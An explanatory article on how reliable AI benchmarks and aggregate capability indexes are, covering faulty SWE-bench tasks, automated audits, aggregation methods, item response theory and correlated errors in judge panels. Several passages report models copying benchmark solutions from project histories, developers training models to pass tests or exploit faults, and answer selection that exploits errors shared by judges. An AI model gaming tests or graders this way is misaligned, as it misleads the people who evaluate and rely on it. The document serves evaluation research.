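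The model could have passed a strict test honestly, since such a test rejects many correct solutions but not all of them, and a model that follows the project's conventions will sometimes choose the name or format that the test requires. It could also have memorised the original solution or found it. The data company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index in mid-June because, according to The Decoder, some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Some of the engineers' verdicts may also be wrong.

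The best model's score on the sound tasks could therefore be anywhere from 70% to 100%, so 80.3% may be too high or too low a measure of its ability. Narrowing the range would require the model's result on each task.

Broken tasks alone can't explain the rise from 23.3%. The rise represents 417 more tasks passed, and at most 249 of those can be tasks that the engineers judged broken. At least 168 must therefore be sound tasks, a gain of at least 35 percentage points on that part of the benchmark. Copied solutions may still have contributed to the improvement, including on sound tasks.

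Replacing one component can change the ranking on an aggregate index. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with another test, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to welcome the benchmark's retirement. The audit may still be right, but a check by someone who doesn't sell models would be useful.

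### Audits across many benchmarks

Expert audits are slow, so they tend to cover one famous benchmark at a time. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent read each task's instructions, marking rules and supporting files, and rated any problem as minor or major, where major means the task is unsolvable. It reported major problems in 25.7% of tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%.

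| Type of benchmark | Tasks | Share with a major problem |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Retrieval | 2,210 | 17.1% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Images and text combined | 8,330 | 24.7% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% |

The agent makes mistakes, so the overall figure could be too high or too low. Reviewers checked 56 of the major problems it had reported, from 12 prominent benchmarks, and fully confirmed 73%, or 91% counting partial matches. If those rates held everywhere, the true share would be closer to 19% to 23%. But the agent also misses problems. A version that could also read records of models' attempts found 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had independently corrected.

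The low rate for mathematics is hard to reconcile with the 42% of FrontierMath problems that Epoch AI changed. One possible reason is that an auditor can spot an ambiguous instruction by reading it, but usually has to solve a problem to discover that the answer key is wrong. Instructions accounted for 65% of the major problems in the mathematics benchmarks. If audits are more likely to miss errors in the answer keys for hard problems, some of the benchmarks that appear to have the fewest faults may be ones that nobody has been able to check.

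Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed some rankings. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that faulty tasks distort comparisons. Averages would rise if most faults cause good solutions to fail, but they would also rise if the removed tasks were fair but hard. For SWE-bench Verified, the manual check is stronger evidence, as reviewers fully confirmed 23 of 25 major problems.

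Epoch AI has started labelling individual benchmarks "verified", "flawed" or "not enough info". Stewart (2026) announced the project, Benchmark Reviews, in *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026 as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which also gives its earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of tasks had errors. OpenAI found faults in at least 16.4% of tasks.

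A label like this is a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether the faults change how models rank, which is what a person combining scores most needs to know. FrontierMath had errors in 42% of its problems and apparently still ranked models in roughly the right order. A benchmark with far fewer faults could rank them badly if one developer's models had learned to exploit those faults. Rescaling an index's scores can allow for tasks that no model can pass, but it won't correct an advantage that only some models have.

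### Sound tasks that measure the wrong thing

A benchmark can mark every answer correctly and still not measure what its name suggests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), an Oxford-led review of 445 benchmark papers, examines this problem, which researchers call a lack of construct validity. Its results cover the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure, the tasks, how they are scored, and the claims that people base on the scores.

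SWE-bench Verified is meant to measure the ability to do software engineering. Its tasks are reported problems in 12 Python projects, and hidden tests score the solutions. AI developers have cited the results as evidence of progress in autonomous software engineering, but each step from the tests to that claim needs its own justification.

Epoch AI concludes that the benchmark tests whether a model can make simple edits to existing code, which is a narrower skill than the one it is claimed to measure. It says an experienced engineer could complete about 90% of the tasks in under an hour. The people who checked the tasks for OpenAI rated 39% as trivial changes taking less than 15 minutes, and only three tasks as needing more than four hours.

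A benchmark score on small code edits can be a good guide to wider programming ability while nobody optimises for it. But if developers train models specifically on small edits, the score may rise without the models getting any better at designing large programs. This would be another case of causal Goodhart.

*Measuring what Matters* also recommends measuring the phenomenon "and only the phenomenon". This is difficult in agent benchmarks because a model's score also depends on the software that connects it to the task. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the tools, working environment and token limits it uses for SWE-bench Verified, and key models scored significantly higher when it retested them. Two published scores for the same model may therefore differ only because the test setups differed.

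Code that passes a benchmark's tests may still not be good enough to use. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR took solutions that had passed the automatic tests in Epoch AI's runs and asked four current maintainers of the projects whether they would merge them. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and maintainers merge it if they accept it. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. They would have rejected many of the solutions.

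OpenAI's audit found that some tests on SWE-bench Verified reject fixes that work, but others pass code that the project's maintainers wouldn't accept. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study that found insufficient tests in 5.2% of the benchmark's tasks. Even if the tests perfectly checked whether the code works, maintainers could still object that it is hard to read or doesn't fit the rest of the project.

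The study's four maintainers came from only three of the 12 projects, which supply 95 of the 500 tasks. METR found that this sample was representative in how often models passed the tests, but maintainers of the other nine projects may be more or less strict. The tasks in the sample are also small. The original human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in METR's previous study of the subject.

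A refusal also doesn't mean a solution is useless. As OpenAI notes in its audit of SWE-bench Pro, maintainers and contributors often discuss a change at length before it is ready. A human contributor whose first version fell short would get comments and try again, so a fair comparison would give the model the same chance.

This can distort a ranking when maintainers refuse a larger share of one model's passing solutions than another's. Suppose model A passes the tests on 70% of tasks and model B on 75%, but maintainers would merge 80% of A's passing solutions and 60% of B's. B scores higher on the benchmark, but A produces acceptable code for 56% of tasks and B for 45%. If maintainers refused the same share of both models' passing solutions, the benchmark would overstate how useful each model is but still rank them correctly. Unequal rates are more likely if some developers train their models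 only to pass tests.

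## How aggregate scores are calculated

The formula for an aggregate score determines how much faulty or over-optimised benchmarks affect it. Evaluators usually average each model's scores across benchmarks, average its ranks, or fit a statistical model in which a single hidden ability explains every score.

The choice can decide which model comes first. Suppose model A scores 90 on a mathematics test and 50 on tests of coding, science and law, while model B scores 55 on all four:

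| | Maths | Coding | Science | Law | Mean score | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 1.75 |
| Model B | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 1.25 |

A has the higher mean score, but B is ahead on three of the four tests, so it has the better mean rank (1 is best).

### The weighted mean

If $S_{ib}$ is the score of model $i$ on benchmark $b$ and $w_b$ is that benchmark's weight, the weighted mean is

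$$M_i = \sum_b w_b\, S_{ib}, \qquad \sum_b w_b = 1.$$

In the table, every weight is a quarter. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, call multi-task benchmarks that average scores like this cardinal. One example is BIG-bench, a large set of language tasks that ranks models by average accuracy. A model's mean depends only on its own scores, so testing more models cannot change whether model A is ahead of model B.

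Apart from the weights, the mean counts a point the same on every benchmark. A's lead of 35 points in maths outweighs three deficits of 5 points, even if the lead took a week of extra training and 5 points in law would take a year. As Zhang and Hardt point out, a mean rewards progress on easy tasks more than on hard ones. A developer who wants a higher mean therefore has an incentive to work on whichever benchmark is easiest to improve.

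The weights are a choice too. In the example, A is ahead of B only if maths has a weight above 12.5%. The right weight depends on what the user needs. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for different professions, with weights based on how often each capability comes up in that kind of work. The finance and accounting index gives 30% of the weight to multi-step office tasks and 25% to business knowledge.

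A benchmark's influence on the mean also depends on how widely its scores are spread. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 60% of the maths questions, so correct answers to them don't count. A's maths score drops to 36 and B's to 22. A is still better at maths, but B now has the higher mean, 46.75 to A's 46.5.

### The mean rank

Ranks get rid of the problem of units. If $r_{ib}$ is model $i$'s rank on benchmark $b$, its mean rank over $n$ benchmarks is

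$$\bar r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_b r_{ib}.$$

HELM, a widely used evaluation suite, ranks models by mean win rate, which gives the same order as mean rank when no benchmark has ties. A model ranked $r$ out of $m$ on a benchmark beats $m - r$ others, so model $i$'s mean win rate, as Zhang and Hardt define it, is $(m - \bar r_i)/m$, where $\bar r_i$ is its mean rank across benchmarks.

The faulty maths key would not affect this method, because A still comes first in maths and B second. But a lead of 35 points now counts for no more than a lead of 5. A model's rank also depends on which other models the evaluators have tested. Suppose they add three models that score 60, 70 and 80 in maths and 40 or less on everything else:

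| | Rank in maths | Rank on each other test | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Model B | 5 | 1 | 2.0 |

A is now ahead of B, although neither model has changed. None of the three new models has a mean score above 50, and B beats each of them on three of the four tests. Their only effect is to push B down from second to fifth in maths. A's developer could do this on purpose by releasing three cheap models trained heavily on maths.

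In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found similar reversals in HELM's results for the 57 subjects of MMLU. They ranked models by accuracy, speed and length of output, then averaged the ranks. On world history, Claude 3 Opus was third out of 15 models and GPT-3.5 was fifth. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus dropped to fifth and GPT-3.5 rose to fourth. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered only Claude's rank for speed. Reversals of this kind occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

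### Arrow's theorem and the price of diversity

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no way of combining rankings is free of such problems. Zhang and Hardt restate his theorem with benchmarks as the voters and models as the candidates. Given at least three of each, no method that uses only rankings can produce a consistent overall ranking and also meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of rankings that the benchmarks might produce.
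- If every benchmark ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how each benchmark ranks those two. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single benchmark always determines the overall ranking.

Mean rank breaks the independence condition, as adding the three extra models showed. Majority voting satisfies it, because B beats A by three tests to one whatever other models are included. But majority voting can produce cycles. On HELM's formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two of three, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two of three. Gordienko and colleagues searched through sets of three measures and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

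Gordienko and colleagues mainly argue that evaluators can often avoid the impossibility, because real measures don't produce every conceivable combination of rankings. Majority voting gives a consistent order when the rankings are "single-peaked", meaning that models can be lined up, for example from small to large, so that each measure is highest at one point and falls off on either side. Speed might peak at the small end and accuracy at the large end. They checked 3,486 combinations of models and measures and found that 1,426 of them (41%) had this structure in all 57 subjects. The structure is therefore common enough to be worth checking for, but it can't be assumed.

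The theorem doesn't apply to the weighted mean, which uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Zhang and Hardt wanted to know whether means were stable in practice, and how stability related to the variety of tasks in a collection. They measured diversity by how much the tasks disagree about the ranking. If $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks over $n$ tasks, $\bar R$ is the average of these sums and $m$ is the number of models, diversity is

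$$W = 1 - \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}{n^2(m^3 - m)}.$$

Diversity is 0 when all tasks rank the models identically and 1 when their disagreements leave every model with the same rank sum. For models A and B alone, the rank sums are 7 and 5, so the diversity is 0.75.

One study measured sensitivity by the largest change in the ranking that researchers could cause with alterations that should be irrelevant. For benchmarks that combine models' ranks across tasks, they added weaker models. For benchmarks that average scores, their alterations included replacing some correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on a task without changing their expected order.

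Across seven collections that use means and eleven that use ranks, the more diverse ones had less stable rankings. None balanced diversity and stability better than a straight line between two extremes: copies of a single task, which are perfectly stable but have no diversity, and random rankings. Zhang and Hardt measured the worst case by deliberately searching for it. An ordinary update would usually change a ranking less, but a developer looking for a favourable set of rivals or tasks would also be searching deliberately.

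An aggregate can cancel its components' errors only if the benchmarks are varied, because near-copies of one test share its faults. But varied benchmarks also make the final ranking depend more on how the scores are scaled and which models are included.

### A fitted latent ability

Exam boards face a related problem when pupils sit papers of different difficulty. Their usual solution is item response theory, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply it to language models. The probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

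$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in reward modelling. The model's ability is $\theta_i$ and the question's difficulty is $b_j$. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination $a_j$ determines how steeply that chance rises with ability. Researchers choose the values that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable.

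If strong and weak models get a question right equally often, a correct answer is little evidence of ability, so the fit gives it little weight. Hofmann and colleagues found that many such questions had the wrong answer in the answer key. Their method also picks questions to suit each model. With 10 questions per benchmark, its predictions of a model's rank on a second benchmark of the same capability were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for an earlier method.

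The theory assumes that once a model's ability is known, its answer to one question carries no information about its answer to another. Contamination breaks this assumption. If a benchmark has leaked into a model's training data, the model will get many of the benchmark's questions right together, far more than its ability would predict.

Hofmann and colleagues fitted a single ability across six benchmarks and got worse results than with a separate ability for each benchmark.

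The same formula works for whole tests, with a test's average score in place of the probability. Suppose evaluators already know the difficulty and slope of the four tests that A and B took, and choose each model's ability to minimise the squared errors. If all four tests have the same difficulty and slope, the best-fitting ability is the one that predicts the model's mean score, so A comes first. If the maths test has only a quarter of the others' slope, B comes first, with an ability of 0.21 against A's 0.13 (taking all the difficulties as 0 and the other slopes as 1). Scoring 90 on a test with such a shallow slope would require an enormous ability, which A's three scores of 50 make implausible, so the best fit treats most of A's maths lead as error.

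In practice, the slopes and difficulties come from the results of other models, so adding models can change the order of A and B, as it can with ranks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index is a latent ability fitted to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which gives the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

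$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big).$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ reflects how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, scores climb quickly once models reach that level. The fitting procedure minimises the squared differences between actual and predicted scores, with a small penalty on extreme parameter values.

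The original data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but included only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores. A plain mean would be badly misleading because some models were tested mostly on easy benchmarks and others mostly on hard ones. The statistical fit can compare models that have no benchmark in common, provided they are linked through benchmarks shared with other models.

Suppose model X took only an easy test and scored 80%, while model Y took only a hard test and scored 40%. Model Z took both, scoring 90% on the easy test and 30% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, Z's scores imply that the hard test is 3.0 units more difficult than the easy one. Y must then be 1.3 units more capable than X.

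The data don't determine the scale, because adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does doubling both while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-5 then has a capability of 2.65 and GPT-4 has 1.60, which correspond to predicted WinoGrande scores of 93% and 83%. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. It refits everything when new results arrive, so a model's value may shift slightly even if nobody has retested it.

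A benchmark influences a model's estimated capability most when the model is on the steep part of the curve. The curve's steepness at a predicted score $p$ is $\alpha_b\,p(1-p)$. With the same slope parameter, the curve is about 25 times steeper at a score of 50% than at 99%. This is why Epoch AI can describe harder benchmarks as more informative, at least for strong models. Easy benchmarks are more informative for a weak model that scores close to zero on all the harder ones.

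The current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards. For the other 14, including GSM8K, MMLU and HellaSwag, it uses scores that developers reported. The index still includes SWE-bench Verified.

For each benchmark, Epoch AI keeps the highest score a model achieved under any setting, such as different amounts of thinking time. This is meant to capture the upper end of what the model can do, and it prevents a badly configured run from lowering a good model's score. But the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, which favours models tested in more settings. A model's highest scores on different benchmarks may also come from different settings, with no single setting able to achieve them all.

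Each benchmark score enters the fit as a single number, whether it summarises the roughly 16,000 questions of MMLU or the 43 problems of FrontierMath's hardest tier. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves therefore effectively doubles its weight. The current set has separate entries for FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4, for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and for two versions of OSWorld, a test of computer use. The paired tests differ in content and difficulty, so the splits aren't arbitrary, but a developer who trains for one kind of task can still have the improvement counted twice.

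Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as 0 and the highest attainable score counts as 1. If guessing earns $g$ and a share $\varepsilon$ of the tasks is faulty, a straight-line rescaling of a score $s$ is

$$s' = \frac{s - g}{1 - \varepsilon - g}.$$

For Tiers 1–3 of the original FrontierMath, Epoch AI uses an error rate of 43%, so a raw score of 40% becomes 40/57, or 70%, with no allowance for guessing. This rescaling is correct if models never get credit on faulty problems. If a model does get credit on one, perhaps by reproducing a mistake in the answer key, the rescaling turns that mark into 1.75 marks. When a model has results on both the original and corrected versions, Epoch AI uses only the corrected version's results.

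Missing scores are a separate problem because developers may report only the benchmarks on which their model did well, and the formula cannot account for the results they left out. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk and says that its own tests and independent leaderboards reduce it, because both include poor results as well as good ones.

No term in the formula stands for optimisation towards a test. Suppose training in test technique has the same effect on every benchmark as raising a model's capability by $h$, without making it any more useful. Its predicted score becomes

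$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m + h - D_b)\big),$$

which is exactly what an honest model of capability $C_m + h$ would get. More benchmarks of the same kind can't separate the two. If the training helps on only one benchmark, the fit treats part of the gain as capability and leaves the rest as a residual, a gap between actual and predicted score. Giving every model a separate bonus on every benchmark wouldn't solve the problem, because there would be as many unknown bonuses as scores.

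One model's inflated score can also distort comparisons between other models. Suppose Z, the model that connected X and Y, would have scored 80% on the easy test but got 90% because the questions had leaked. The hard test is then only 2.2 units harder than the easy one, and Y's lead over X should have been 0.4 units instead of 1.3. In the real index, many models connect most pairs of benchmarks, so a single inflated score distorts comparisons less. But if the makers of the strongest models all train for the same benchmark, its scores will rise more steeply with capability, and the fit may give that benchmark a higher slope and therefore more influence.

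Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than others do. If they do, the index understates the gap between open and proprietary models.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't describe everything a model can do. They chose it as the simplest version to try, and defend it on the grounds that the results broadly agree with expert opinion and predict most benchmark scores well.

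### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis publishes a weighted mean. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations for version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026:

| Category | Evaluations and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work, 25% | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding, 25% | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
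| Science, 25% | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
| General, 25% | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

The company tests every model itself under standard conditions, so it doesn't have to estimate missing results. It makes the strong claim that its own index is a more useful summary than any other existing metric.

AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks, doesn't produce a percentage. Its result is an Elo rating, based partly on head-to-head comparisons between models. The index converts this rating to a score with

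$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Elo} - 500}{2000},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 at medium effort, whose rating Artificial Analysis fixes at 1,000, therefore gets 0.25. Elo ratings shift as new models join the comparisons, so the company freezes each model's rating for the index when it adds the model. This keeps totals stable, but Sebastian Raschka, who publishes his own breakdown of the index, notes that recalculating a total from the current ratings can give a different answer.

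Language models do at least some of the marking in AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf, FrontierCode and HLE-Diamond, which together carry 45% of the weight. For AA-Briefcase, the company uses panels of three models from different developers as judges to reduce bias towards any one model family, but this would not correct a fault that all the judges share.

Artificial Analysis often replaces the evaluations in its index, which changes the scale. In August 2026, it gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 on version 4.1.1, the highest at the time (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A month later, it gave the same model 51 on version 4.3. The top score on the index also fell, from 63 to 53, because the tests had become harder. Anyone who plotted the published scores without checking the version would wrongly conclude that AI had become less capable.

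GPT-6 Astra's position changed within days. On version 4.2, which Artificial Analysis announced on 4 September, it was second to Claude Fable 5.1 and 4 points ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On version 4.3, it scored 53, level with Fable 5.1 and 6 points ahead of Sol. Version 4.3 replaced two evaluations with a combined weight of 15% and changed how it sent page images in GDP.pdf, a test of reading long documents. Astra's published result on that test fell from 33.2% to 31%.

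The component results from Artificial Analysis show roughly where the 6 points came from:

| Component | Weight in version 4.3 | Change from Sol to Astra | Effect on index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate | 5% | 92% to 51% | +2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (new) | 10% | 40% to 59% | +1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | about +90 Elo | +0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA (new) | 5% | 60% to 69% | +0.4 |
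| GDP.pdf | 10% | 27% to 31% | +0.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | +4 points | +0.4 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 10% | about −45 Elo | −0.2 |

The values in the two Elo rows are based on the assumption that version 4.3 used the same 2,000-point range as the current version. The other four evaluations and rounding account for the remaining difference of about 0.3 points.

Two-thirds of Astra's lead over Sol comes from components with a combined weight of 15%. Hallucination rate, or how often a model makes up answers, has half the weight of accuracy on the same questions but contributes about five times as much to the lead, because the two models differ much more on it. The two new evaluations account for 2.3 points of the lead, so the switch to them probably explains most of its growth from 4 points to 6. The published figures are rounded, so a more exact answer isn't possible.

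The new version is not necessarily worse. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, because models had saturated it. To make gaming harder, it also raised the weight of evaluations with private questions or answers from 20% to 45% over the two updates. It says it had held back changes to keep the index stable through recent model launches, then decided that the pace of progress required an immediate update. But changing the tests around the launch of a major model makes it hard to tell how much of a new ranking is due to the model and how much to the choice of tests. Publishing both versions side by side for a few months would let readers see the difference.

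## What averaging removes from the errors and what it leaves

Averaging scores across many benchmarks reduces errors that differ from one benchmark to another, because scores that are too high offset scores that are too low. It does not reduce an error that raises a model's score on every benchmark. The accuracy of an aggregate score therefore depends on how strongly the errors in its component scores correlate, and developers who optimise for the aggregate can strengthen that correlation.

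### The error in an average

Suppose an evaluator averages $J$ scores for a model. Each score has an error with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, and $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors in two different scores. The variance of a sum equals all the individual variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. Here there are $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ pairs, so the error in the average, $\bar e$, has variance

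$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{J^2}\Big(J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2\Big) = \frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

The effective number of scores, $J_{\text{eff}}$, is how many scores with independent errors would give an equally accurate average. Survey researchers have long used an equivalent formula, because ten people from one household usually give them less information than ten strangers would.

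Take 40 benchmarks whose errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the error in the mean has a standard deviation of $5/\sqrt{40}$, or 0.8 points. If $\rho$ is 0.2, the 40 benchmarks are worth only 4.5 independent ones, and the figure is 2.3 points. Adding more benchmarks then hardly helps:

| Benchmarks | Error in the mean, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
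| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 2.2 | 3.5 |

However many benchmarks there are, the effective number can't exceed $1/\rho$, which is 5 when $\rho$ is 0.2.

A positive correlation means that a model whose score is too high on one benchmark tends to score too high on the others. The simplest cause is that each benchmark's error combines a shared part, such as skill at taking tests, with a separate part of its own. When $\rho$ is 0.2, the shared part has a standard deviation of 2.2 points and the separate parts 4.5 points each. Averaging 40 benchmarks reduces the separate parts to 0.7 points but leaves the shared part at 2.2.

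This affects how large a lead must be to show that one model is better. If the two models' errors are independent, the error in the gap between their means has a standard deviation of 1.1 points when $\rho$ is 0 and 3.3 points when it is 0.2. A 3-point lead is fairly convincing in the first case but could easily be due to error in the second.

Researchers have estimated effective numbers for panels of AI judges, which are language models or reward models that score answers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites a study by Guneet Kohli in which nine leading models from seven families provided only about two independent votes. By the formula above, that implies an average correlation of about 0.44.

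### Two kinds of inflation

Suppose a developer trains a model on material that resembles 2 of the 40 benchmarks, and its scores on those two rise by 20 points without any gain in quality. The mean rises by 1 point. The two scores are now 19 points above the level expected from the new mean, nearly four times the usual error of 5 points, so anyone who looks at the individual results will notice them. An evaluator could remove most of the inflation by dropping both benchmarks or using the median.

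Another developer trains a model in general test technique, and all 40 scores rise by 4 points. The mean and median also rise by 4. The differences between the model's scores don't change, so no single result looks suspicious.

The second developer's mean rose four times as much as the first's because its scores rose by a total of 160 points, against 40 for the first. But if the first developer's 40 points had been spread evenly, each score and the mean would have risen by 1, and no benchmark would have stood out either.

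### Why agreement can't reveal shared error

A natural check on a panel of judges is whether its members agree. Afrin and Shihab measure disagreement by the variance of the judges' scores for the same answer:

$$D = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(r_j - \bar r)^2,$$

where $r_j$ is judge $j$'s score and $\bar r$ is the panel's mean. The answer's true quality is part of every score, so it cancels when the mean is subtracted. An error common to all the judges cancels in the same way. If the judges use the same scale and none is generally harsher than the others, the expected disagreement is

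$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho).$$

Adding this to the variance of the error in the mean gives exactly $\sigma^2$. Each judge's error variance therefore divides into a part that shows up as disagreement and a part that stays in the average. For 40 judges whose errors have a standard deviation of 5:

| ρ | Expected disagreement | Variance of the error in the mean |
|---|---|---|
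| 0 | 24.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 19.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 12.2 | 12.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 25 |

If individual accuracy is held fixed, judges who agree more closely have a less accurate average. In practice nobody knows $\sigma$, so close agreement could mean that the judges make small errors or that they make the same large ones.

Other statistics calculated from the scores also can't distinguish quality from an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge gives answer A 8 points and answer B 6. A may really be 2 points better, or both answers may be worth 7, with every judge adding a point for A's confident tone and taking one off for B's hesitant tone. The scores are the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general by adding any function $h$ with mean zero to the quality of the answers and subtracting it from every judge's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged.

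Some statistical methods for combining judges separate shared errors from quality by assuming a form for the errors. Another approach is to use outside evidence of quality, but that evidence may be imperfect. Researchers often use a stronger judge as the reference and treat any difference from its score as error, so the reference's own mistakes look like errors shared by the other judges. If the stronger judge rates an answer 3 points too low, every other judge appears 3 points more generous than it is.

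In a simulation where the error in the panel's mean had a true variance of 0.625, a noisy reference raised the estimated variance to 1.63. Comparing the panel with two references whose errors were independent lowered the estimate to 0.62. Real references may not have independent errors. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as references. The models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model must have measured quality poorly on those prompts.

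### Selecting by a panel's average score

Shared errors do more harm when a developer uses the average to select answers, because the winner then tends to be one that the whole panel overrates. Afrin and Shihab bound the effect for a developer who keeps the top-scoring of $K$ answers. If $v$ is the variance of the error in the panel's mean, and the errors have light tails like those of a normal distribution, the winner's expected overstatement is at most

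$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

plus any constant by which the panel overrates all answers to the prompt. (Strictly, $v$ is a number that controls the tails, but it equals the variance for normal errors.) The winner's quality falls short of the best available answer's by at most twice this amount on average.

For the panel of 40 judges, the bound on overstatement with 100 answers is 2.4 points if $\rho$ is 0 and 7.1 points if it is 0.2. With 10,000 answers, the bounds rise to 3.4 and 10.1 points. When errors are independent, doubling the number of judges offsets the larger search. When $\rho$ is 0.2, even infinitely many judges would only reduce the bound from 10.1 to 9.6 points.

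The formula gives an upper bound, and the actual overstatement may grow more slowly. For independent normal errors, the largest error among the $K$ answers grows at this rate, but the error of the top-scoring answer is usually smaller, because its score also depends on its true quality. In the earlier example of selecting among 100 answers with normal noise, the overstatement was 1.02, while the bound would be 2.15.

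Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of answers, with normally distributed errors. The average overstatement was at most 56% of its bound, and the average loss of quality was at most 12% of its bound. These results confirm the algebra and the code, but they can't show whether real judges' errors meet the assumptions.

Their tests with real reward models are small. In one test, which kept the highest-scoring of 32 answers, replacing a single judge with a panel of four reduced overstatement by 33% for one answer-writing model and 46% for another. The loss of quality relative to the best available answer fell by only 10% and 16%. The four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. All these figures use another reward model to measure quality, so the estimate of 1.5 could be too low because of noise in that model's scores, or too high if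 that model shares the panel's faults.

Another test avoided this problem by using mathematics problems with known answers. For 44 of the 120 test problems, at least one of the 32 candidate answers was correct. Selecting by the mean of five judges' scores gave a correct answer for 12 problems, and using only the judge that had done best beforehand gave a correct answer for 9. Averaged over all possible panels, five judges did slightly better than one. Selecting by the minimum score or by any of several weighted rules gave 13, only one more than the plain mean, so the test was too small to show which rule is best. The model that wrote the answers was also very weak, solving about 3% of the problems per attempt.

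### How far the analogy with benchmarks goes

The variance formula applies to benchmarks as well as judges, and in both cases disagreement between scores doesn't reveal shared errors. But judges rate the same answer for the same quality, so once they use a common scale, any difference between their scores is error. Benchmarks measure different skills, so differences between their scores can also reflect real differences in ability. A model that scores 19 points higher in chemistry than expected from its average may have been trained on the test questions, or it may be good at chemistry.

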